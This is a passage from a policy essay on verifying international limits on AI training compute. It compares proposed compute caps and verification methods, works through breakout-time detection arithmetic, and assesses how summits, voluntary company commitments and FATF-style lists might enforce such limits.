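Most proposals limit training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a chip, but the proposed limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a level that no training run may exceed. The 2025 draft treaty sets it at 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal at 10²⁵, and two more at 10²⁷. For comparison, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the most powerful models of that year were trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP.

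Any fixed compute cap goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a cap fixed at 10²⁵ would then stop covering it. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and each cut would bring smaller data centres and more companies under inspection.

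A treaty against a particular danger has reason to lower compute thresholds, but ordinary regulation creates pressure to raise them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, which gives a regulator that wants to concentrate on the leading developers reason to raise it. Some researchers want to raise the Act's threshold to 10²⁶.

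A limit on tested capability would target the danger more directly. But a test can find a capability only in a model that is already at least partly trained, and Baker and colleagues warn that a benchmark score may fail to capture what a policy is meant to prevent. A limit on pace might restrict the compute companies use for automated AI research, or the improvement from one model to the next on a measure such as perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Checking either kind of pace limit would require far more knowledge of a company's internal work than counting its chips.

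Baker and colleagues doubt that limits on compute can keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models while others prepare defences. On that view, the parties should judge a verified limit by how much time it gives for that preparation.

An orchestrator can propose a definition without a right of access. It can also bring scientists together, compare measures and recommend revisions as the technology changes. But to make a revised number binding, states must either agree to each change or authorise an organisation to make changes for them.

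### Declaring chips and data centres

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, companies declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they use them for, including the models, data and code. A voluntary body can collect such declarations from willing companies, but it can't tell whether its list is complete, and a company that leaves something off breaks no rule.

National rules have gone only a little further. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them, and the American government revoked its reporting order in January 2025. China requires more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing of models. This shows that legally binding declarations are practicable in one of the two countries that matter most, though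 an international body would still learn only what the Chinese government chose to share.

Lists of sites are easier to share than details of how the sites are used, because those details include the models and algorithms that rivals would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though an enemy could have used that information to choose targets.

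### Checking what the parties declare

At a declared data centre, an inspector has to establish that the chips did the work the operator reported and that this work accounts for all of their capacity. The inspector also has to check that the resulting models have the required properties. A safety test proves little unless the model that passed it is the one the company uses.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" to verify a limit, with American and Chinese inspectors working inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, code and computing records. They would also question employees, and would look first at the computing jobs that use the most compute. The article argues that this would need permission but no new technology. It responds to worries about trade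 secrets by arguing that AI companies already leak so much to foreign spies that inspectors would change little.

That answer is the weakest part of the argument. A government may know that some secrets leak and still refuse to hand over the rest. The article's precedent, American and Russian inspectors counting each other's warheads, also differs because an inspector can count warheads without learning how they work.

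Much technical research tries to avoid this exposure. A hardware feature called Confidential Computing lets two parties agree on a test program, run it on encrypted data and receive only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this for safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design for a device that would record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the record. Software can also recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but only where operators cooperate.

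Checking compliance with research restrictions requires even closer scrutiny. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes software that would scan requests to AI models, and the replies, for signs of forbidden work. It also describes reviews of training data. These checks cover only monitored chips, but those would include the chips in all the largest data centres, so the checks could still stop a developer from applying a forbidden discovery there.

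The main methods differ a great deal in readiness and in the access they require:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness in 2026 | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How many chips exist and who owns them | Partly working, from public and commercial records | Suppliers' production and sales records |
| On-site inspection | What happens at a known site | Possible without new technology, according to AI Frontiers | The host's permission |
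| National intelligence | Signs of undeclared sites or work | In use for other purposes; effectiveness for AI unclear | None from the target |
| Whistleblower channels | Breaches that employees know about | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear | A safe way to report |
| Model evaluation | Whether a model has dangerous capabilities | In use by agreement; tests remain limited | The model itself |
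| Network taps and power sensors | Whether reported work matches actual work | Needs further research and trials | Installation at the site |
| On-chip metering | How much computing each chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread | Chipmakers' cooperation |

Ansari cites an estimate from earlier research that, if chipmakers started now, chips with built-in metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari worries that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, which would make any hardware rule harder to apply.

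In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, writes that a pause on training agreed today would probably require shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the centres run again. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat shutdown as the dependable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. A state that wants strong verification now therefore has to expose secrets by letting inspectors read nearly everything, or lose output by switching chips off. Either is a much larger sacrifice than companies have so far made to join a voluntary code.

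Voluntary cooperation can make verification easier. British government testers already evaluate models by agreement with developers, and Baker and colleagues list voluntary pilots and research funding among the ways to get better tools ready. Export controls offer another chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers video inspections of data centres, which are fairly established, and a newer technique that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a trusted server. The paper presents these checks as a trial for later AI agreements, though they can only detect violations.

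But the host chooses which sites an invited inspector sees and when, and can end the visit at any time. Inspectors need a legal right to choose the place and time themselves, and to come back after a finding the host dislikes.

### Looking for what nobody declared

The search for undeclared sites can start with the chip supply. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for roughly a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

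Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified facilities holding only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large and visible ones. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but are much less useful for smaller ones. Smaller data centres are also far more numerous, with one estimate putting the worldwide total at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

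Whether a cap can be verified therefore depends heavily on its level. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, which is plausible in a well-run cluster, a site with 10,000 of them would need about eight years to reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only a month to reach 10²⁵. A site with 1,000 chips, well below the size that satellites reliably find, could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ in a month. A stricter cap may cover more of the dangerous models but be harder to verify.

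Tracking new chips from the factory would make the search easier, because monitors would have to find hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. Tracking is realistic for now because the supply chain depends on a few firms. One company makes the most advanced lithography machines, three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and one produces almost all of the most advanced processors. These firms could share their records voluntarily, but if any of them refused, there would be a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking feasible but regard hidden capacity as the problem most likely to defeat verification as the cap falls.

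Wasil and colleagues list several other methods that need no permission from the suspected state, including satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence and informants. An orchestrator could commission some of this work, but it has no spy agency, and states may not want to share their intelligence.

Informants are the cheapest source of information. The American securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their tips lead to, and it paid 83 million dollars to three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch. A voluntary body could run a confidential hotline for AI workers. But only governments can protect informants from dismissal or prosecution, and a government will be least willing to do so when they expose its own secret project.

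### Judging the evidence and responding

Most evidence will be ambiguous. A monthly check of 1,000 data centres would produce ten false alarms if the method wrongly flagged 1 percent of sites. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly demanding responses to a suspicious finding: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt at the site, and partial penalties. Nuclear inspectors begin in much the same way. *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026), Gevorgyan's interview with the safeguards expert Tariq Rauf, describes how the IAEA maps the routes by which a state might divert material to weapons, watches for purchases that would fill gaps in the state's technology, and asks questions if it finds an undeclared plant.

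A body without powers can also ask questions and publish its assessment of the answers, but it can't require a state to reply. As Baker and colleagues note, a treaty can make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself, and nuclear inspectors may presume that the refusal hides a worse one. If the state never had a duty to answer, its silence is much weaker evidence, since it may only be protecting its secrets.

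Even the IAEA leaves punishment to others. It reports apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. Governments would also decide how to respond to a breach of an AI limit. Researchers have given that response much less attention than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten stop once a breach is discovered, and Wasil and colleagues leave the response to future work. Even less has been done in practice, where the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an online tracker compiled before the UN's scientific panel on AI began work, lists no existing initiative on compliance mechanisms.

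### Finding a breach in time

Monitors need to detect a breach before the violator gains a decisive lead. Nuclear inspectors likewise need to notice missing material before a state can build a bomb with it. Patrick Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, notes that the IAEA has used timely detection as a standard. Wasil and colleagues borrow the idea for AI when they ask for warnings that are both early and reliable.

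Breakout time is the time a violator needs to turn a breach into an advantage that others can no longer undo. If breakout takes B months and an effective response takes r months, monitors have n = B − r months to find the breach. If they have a chance p of finding it in any given month, their chance of finding it in time is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose monitors have a 0.3 chance of detecting a violation each month, and a response takes three months. If breakout takes twelve months, monitors have nine months to detect the violation in time, and the probability that they do is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 0.96. If breakout takes six months, they have three months, and the probability drops to 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Restoring it to 0.96 through better detection alone would require a monthly chance of 0.66. Cutting the response time to one month instead would raise the probability to 0.83.

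A monthly chance of detection of 0.3 amounts to almost 0.99 over a year. In the earlier model of cheating, that deters a state even when cheating is worth 20. But in that model, the honest state could rejoin the race on equal terms. With a six-month breakout, about one breach in three would succeed before anyone could stop it, and a state that knew this might take the risk.

The formula also overestimates the chance of detection, because it treats each month's search as independent. A site that satellites missed in March will probably look the same in April. Suppose half of the possible hidden sites are undetectable to monitors, and each of the others has a 0.6 chance of being found each month. The average chance in the first month is still 0.3, but the probability of finding a breach within nine months falls from 0.96 to 0.50. Combining different methods, such as informants and satellites,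 is therefore more useful than repeating one of them.

Nobody has measured breakout time for AI. If the advantage came from finishing a single training run that took one month, a three-month response would be too late unless monitors had noticed the site during construction. If the advantage came only after a long period of further research and deployment, states would have longer to respond. States can gain time by agreeing in advance how they would respond. An orchestrator could help them draw up such plans but could not oblige them to follow through.

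### Can outsiders do the monitoring?

Treaty bodies rarely gather all their own evidence. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) argues that who does the monitoring depends on whether governments want to protect the victims of a breach, and whether the victims can easily notice the breach and tell who caused it. Exporters notice an illegal trade barrier quickly, and their governments take up the complaint. Victims of human rights abuses also know what has happened, but their own government is usually responsible, so non-governmental organisations carry the information abroad. When Japan submitted a report to the UN Human Rights Committee in 1987, twelve Japanese organisations published their own reports to challenge it.

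Nuclear weapons are different. Other states badly want to know about a secret programme, but they feel no effect from it unless the violator tests a bomb, which a worldwide seismic network can detect. Domestic opponents seldom know the secrets either. South Africa kept its nuclear work largely out of public view for twenty years. Dai argues that because states had a strong interest in this information and no easy way to get it, they funded the IAEA and gave it inspection powers that grew over decades.

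A secret training run has the same features, so the theory points towards central inspection for AI limits. Outsiders can more easily monitor rules about released products, because anyone can test a model that is on sale. Baker and colleagues caution that such tests miss everything a developer keeps for its own use.

Dai returned to the subject in *Orchestrating monitoring* (2015), a chapter of the book that set out orchestration theory. The chapter argues that international organisations can work around the limits on their powers by enlisting non-state monitors, and that this is efficient and effective under certain circumstances. Conditions are particularly favourable when goals diverge, so that states withhold the means for direct monitoring, and when suitable intermediaries are available.

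AI plainly meets the first condition and partly meets the second. Epoch AI located data centres from building permits, company documents and satellite images, without an inspector's powers. In the nuclear field, Wasil and colleagues mention that private analysts at the Open Nuclear Network used commercial satellite images to spot new tunnels at China's Lop Nur test site. An orchestrator could fund more of this work, set common standards for it and bring the results to governments' attention. Employees of AI companies could add information from inside.

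However, outsiders can gather more evidence about some countries than others. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace to a particular company, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. Permits and company documents are likely to reveal more about a country with an open press and detailed corporate disclosure than about one without them. If outsiders did all the monitoring, the United States might have to accept a limit under which its compliance was much more visible than China's.

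The conditions in Dai's work explain when states and organisations choose a way of monitoring, not how many breaches it finds. Dai says that the arrangements in use are not necessarily the best at finding every violation. An AI limit can tolerate far fewer missed breaches than a trade or human rights treaty can, and outside monitors have the least information when the project is small, secret and run by a state.

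Orchestrated monitoring is most useful for watching large data centres and the chip trade, and for telling inspectors where to look. Checking what happens inside a data centre requires access that the owner cannot withdraw. Dai observes that under human rights treaties, a government that votes to let a central body monitor others also votes to be monitored itself. The United States and China could easily afford an AI inspectorate, but each would have to open its own laboratories to see inside the other's.

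## How endorsement, convening and peer pressure work, and where they stop

An orchestrator that cannot demand entry to a laboratory can still influence the people who run it. It can endorse companies that make promises, convene governments to make promises to one another, or create peer pressure by publishing comparisons that show who is falling behind. All three methods offer a benefit or threaten harm, usually to someone's reputation. Whether that is enough depends on what people must give up to keep their promises, and on whether anyone with more leverage than the orchestrator reacts when they break them.

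### Endorsement

A government that endorses a code of conduct lends its prestige to the companies that sign. They get good publicity, access to officials and perhaps a better chance of avoiding stricter laws. A company gets most of this benefit on the day it signs. If it later breaks its promise, it risks losing that goodwill only if somebody checks its conduct and others care about the result.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and marking AI-generated images. Nobody arranged to monitor compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence, published by the end of 2024, that each company had met each one. The average score was 53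 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. A company that scored zero on an indicator could still have met it without publishing evidence.

Companies tended to do best on promises that required little sacrifice. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Some may have had good reason not to disclose their defences, but at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure is possible. The highest average score, 92 percent for marking AI-generated images and audio, is misleadingly high because companies that made neither passed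 automatically.

The scores cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, while the next eight, who joined two months later, averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Downs and colleagues raised the same problem about treaties.

Companies committed to more at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each signatory had to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. On paper, this is a limit on capability, and a company that kept to it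 could lose its lead.

Many signatories didn't complete even the first step. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the twenty eventual signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had no framework nine months after the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation organisation METR, shows that two of the others had published something more limited. IBM had published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a framework for AI on its devices.

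Existing frameworks commit companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent overall and 6 percent for measures against loss of control. The criteria are demanding for a young field, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The scores are based on what companies wrote, and their practice may be better or worse.

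The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. No company scored above D+ for its preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and the experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so the grades are partly a matter of judgement.

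Its evidence on pause pledges depends less on judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and some had made their restraint conditional on what competitors did. Stelling and colleagues traced several such changes in the texts. Google DeepMind's third framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors already create. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, though it also published a long explanation.

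The companies have a serious argument for these conditions. A developer that stops alone, like a government that does so, gives up its lead while the danger continues elsewhere. But if every company measures its own risk against its competitors', one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since said they would support a slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would do so only if several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that all could verify. The companies are therefore asking for assurance about their rivals, which a government's endorsement cannot give.

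Ordered roughly by cost, the record on these promises is as follows:

| Promise | Main cost to the company | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | Very little | All 16 White House signatories |
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time, exposure to criticism | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories by November 2025 |
| Share non-public information with the government | Some secrecy | 2 of 16 White House signatories by the end of 2024 |
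| Protect model weights | Money, slower research | No public evidence from 11 of 16 White House signatories |
| Stop if risks cannot be contained | Possibly the company's lead | Pause pledges weakened or dropped at four leading developers by June 2026 |

The G7's Hiroshima process tries to supply the reporting that the White House commitments lacked. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler version meant to attract small and medium-sized firms, and announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to report. This widens participation but does not make the reports more reliable. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme as voluntary, self-attested and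 unverified. The OECD itself stresses that it does not endorse or certify the companies it lists, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although they are based in G7 countries.

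When disclosure is voluntary, companies also tend to mention familiar risks more often than catastrophic ones. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 kinds of AI risk. Among the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent mentioned discrimination but only 15 percent mentioned misalignment, meaning AI systems with unintended goals. The sample excludes unlisted developers, including some of the most advanced.

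Saeri and colleagues are nevertheless hopeful about reporting, because company reports on climate change were once just as patchy. A voluntary framework gave companies a common vocabulary in 2017, and regulators later built mandatory standards on it. When Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, they cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to European competitors. The precedent suggests that voluntary reporting can give regulators a basis for rules that change conduct, but it doesn't show that the voluntary stage changed conduct by itself.

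AI companies' commitments only partly fit the whitewashing that orchestration theorists warn about. Because the companies published their promises, METR, SaferAI (where Stelling and colleagues worked) and the Future of Life Institute could compare them and notice when they became weaker. An orchestrator needs intermediaries like these and could fund them or ask companies to give them better access. But so far, exposure has not stopped companies from weakening their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

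That alternative is also limited outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings.

Legislators can later give a voluntary text some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The fines may make companies more careful to keep their commitments, but they also give companies a reason to commit to less.

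### Convening

A convenor provides a venue, an agenda and a deadline. Governments come for information and status. If everyone else brings something to announce, a leader who arrives with nothing looks bad. The deadline can also force a decision that officials would otherwise put off. Convening fails when attendance comes to count as success, when each new host changes the subject, or when the countries that matter most stay away.

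The AI summits have had all three problems, but they have produced more than declarations. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain got the United States and China to sign the same statement about the dangers of advanced AI. Leading developers also agreed there to let governments test new models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, credits Bletchley with starting to build consensus. The Seoul summit six months later brought the companies' commitments, an expanding network of national AI safety institutes and a draft of the first international scientific report on AI safety.

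The Seoul summit was also a fair test of what a deadline can do. The law firm Freshfields reported that 27 countries and the European Union set a goal there of developing shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, with proposals due before the Paris summit. Common thresholds would have been a first step towards a common limit. China was not among the 27. The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and nobody was responsible for asking why. China signed it, but the United States refused. The most tangible result from Paris was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects that started with $400 million.

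By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, the focus had shifted from safety towards the spread and adoption of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The summit's declaration won the support of 86 countries, including the United States and China, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments. Companies made two new voluntary commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* explains that one is to produce evidence about how people use AI in practice. Such evidence is useful to policymakers, but developers give up almost nothing by producing it.

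The United States signed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported. It could sign because the declaration imposed no rules. It might not have signed a text that required more, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress.

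The UN has gone further in bringing countries together. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. The UN's new scientific panel presented its first report. A coalition on child safety, involving France, Spain and UNICEF, showed that a smaller group can use such a meeting to start work without waiting for everyone.

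The Dialogue had much less effect on the companies that build advanced AI. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan diplomat who helped create the Dialogue and the panel, told Stokel-Walker that these companies call for international action but have failed to take part meaningfully in the UN's work. Governments cannot review the two bodies' mandates until 2027 or 2028. They can propose General Assembly resolutions before then, but these do not bind states.

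In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that in the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The UN can assemble nearly every country that would suffer from an AI catastrophe, but only a few of those countries can restrain the developers.

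A convening body can also fail because its members disagree about its role and don't fund it reliably. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 with 15 members and grew to 29. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) explains why it had to merge into the OECD's AI work four years later. Its experts thought they would recommend policy, while several governments insisted that they only supply practical tools. Members had joined on the understanding that they would pay little, so funding was uncertain and staff kept leaving. The commentary estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. That is far less than the cost of training advanced AI, but a lead body without it would struggle even to hold meetings.

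#### When summits moved uranium

The Nuclear Security Summits are a more encouraging example of convening. Barack Obama invited 47 countries to Washington in 2010 to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. The hosts sought national pledges rather than a treaty. They asked each leader to bring a pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift", and to report on it at the next summit. Groups of countries could also make joint pledges, or "gift baskets".

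Some of these pledges led states to give up nuclear material. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, and sent the last of it to Russia in 2012. By 2016, governments had made about 260 commitments at the summits and, by the White House's count, had carried out roughly three-quarters. Obama said that since 2009 states had removed more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from over 50 facilities in 30 countries. Some of those removals would have happened anyway, because American programmes to collect the material began before the summits. But a leader who had to report progress in two years had a reason to speed them up.

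The pledges were also easier to keep than an AI limit would be, because states were giving up material they could do without. Most of the pledged material was in civilian research reactors, many of which could switch to safer fuel. The United States paid for much of the work, and in Ukraine it also funded a new research facility. Anyone could tell whether a shipment had left. The summits did not cover military stocks, which made up more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material, and no nuclear-armed state gave up its weapons because of them.

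The Nuclear Security Summits ended partly because Obama had intended them as a temporary push. The 2016 summit left action plans to five existing organisations, including the UN and the IAEA. But the summits had also lost the support of Russia, which holds more nuclear material than any other country. After its annexation of Crimea wrecked relations with the West, Russia refused to attend the last summit and complained that a small group of states was imposing its views on international organisations. The summits did leave one binding result. They had encouraged governments to ratify stricter treaty rules on protecting nuclear material, which came into force in May 2016.

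AI summits could use the same method. A host could ask each government to commit to one action that others can check, such as opening a named data centre to a trial inspection, and to report on it at the next summit. This would probably work best where the action costs little and somebody else pays for it. A cap on the most advanced models would require a much larger commitment, equivalent to each leader offering up a military stockpile.

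### Peer pressure and the money-laundering lists

In the incentive model, mild peer pressure barely changes a state's decision when the gains from cheating are large. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the most persuasive example of a body without coercive powers turning mild pressure into stronger pressure. The G7 founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later expanded its work to cover terrorist financing. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to following its 40 recommendations, even though these are not a treaty and FATF cannot fine anyone.

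The FATF applies pressure in stages. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries study a government's laws, visit the country and write a report, which the FATF publishes. They rate separately whether the laws meet the recommendations and whether the system works in practice. A country that does badly usually has about a year to improve, after which the FATF may put it on a public "grey list", with an action plan and deadlines. The FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and can call on its members to take countermeasures against them.

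International banks make these lists expensive for the countries on them. A local bank needs correspondent banks abroad, which hold accounts for it and process its payments in dollars or euros. If criminal money passes through those accounts, the correspondent bank may face an enormous penalty at home. HSBC, for example, paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012. So when the FATF lists a country, foreign banks ask for more documents, raise their charges or close accounts. Businesses in the listed country then have a reason to press their government for reform. In orchestration terms, the FATF is the orchestrator, the banks are the intermediaries and the listed government is the target.

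Estimates of the cost of grey-listing vary. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records of international bank payments and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated a much larger effect, an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6 percent of GDP. Countries often have other economic or political troubles when they are listed, so the effect of listing is hard to isolate.

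The political scientist Julia Morse tested whether this pressure changes laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she compared when listed and unlisted countries made it a crime to finance terrorism. Listing significantly increased the chance that a country would adopt such a law. She attributes this largely to banks, which moved resources away from listed countries. On her account, the mechanism works only if markets trust the assessor and the listed country competes for capital.

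Laws have changed more than conduct. In its own 2022 review, the FATF found that the share of countries whose laws satisfied its recommendations had risen from 36 to 76 percent in ten years, but that most countries still did poorly at making those laws work. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the FATF standard that firms that set up companies for clients should check who their customers are. They posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 such firms around the world. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they asked for none at all.

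However, that experiment favours the FATF in one respect, because firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries. Earlier blacklists had mainly targeted tax havens, so heavy pressure may have changed firms' behaviour as well as the law.

The same detail points to a serious weakness in using lists to govern AI. Lists work best against countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. The FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States the lowest possible rating on identifying the real owners of companies, yet the United States has never appeared on the grey list. The black list has done little to change the behaviour of Iran and North Korea, which had few ties to international banks left to lose. An AI limit would have to restrain the United States and China, the countries that other states would find hardest to list and that could best bear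 the consequences.

### Who could play the banks' part for AI

The banks are effective intermediaries because the target needs their services and cannot easily replace them, and because they have their own reasons to react to a listing. Those reasons come largely from hard law, since American and European regulators punish banks that handle criminal money. The FATF's standards are soft, but it can count on national penalties that it doesn't administer. An AI orchestrator would need a group of companies in a similar position.

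Chip suppliers meet the first two conditions best because there are few of them. A supplier that refused to serve a listed developer could slow the developer's next project, although the developer would keep the chips it already had. But suppliers profit from every sale, so they would have little reason to refuse unless their governments made the sale illegal or risky.

Governments are already organising the chip supply chain, but the rivalry between America and China shapes how they do it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that India used the summit to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI. China would hardly treat a blacklist from that alliance as a neutral judgement about safety. By contrast, China has belonged to the FATF since 2007 and takes part in its decisions.

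Cloud providers could cut off a developer that rents computing power from them, and would do so faster than a chip supplier could. They could also watch for suspicious training runs, as banks watch for suspicious payments. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud businesses, have a conflict of interest because they also develop AI and have invested in other leading developers. They would have to police their rivals, their partners and themselves. Cloud providers could probably help stop a small developer from misusing rented chips, but a company with its own data centres would not need them.

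Insurers have better reasons to care about safety, since they pay for accidents. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, count insurance requirements among the soft tools for governing AI. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer with a poor safety rating, or charge it more. This could work for ordinary accidents and lawsuits. But a catastrophe could cost more than everything the insurer owns, and a policy caps what the insurer has to pay, so the insurer has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond the cap. A developer could also go without insurance unless the law required it.

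Investors can withhold the huge sums that AI developers need. Stelling and colleagues suggest that ratings of safety frameworks could help investors judge their exposure to AI risks. If a bad rating predicted lawsuits or lost sales, investors might demand changes. But investors also gain when their company wins the AI race, and like its managers, they would bear only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. They might therefore lose money by heeding a safety rating, whereas banks have a financial reason to heed the FATF's list.

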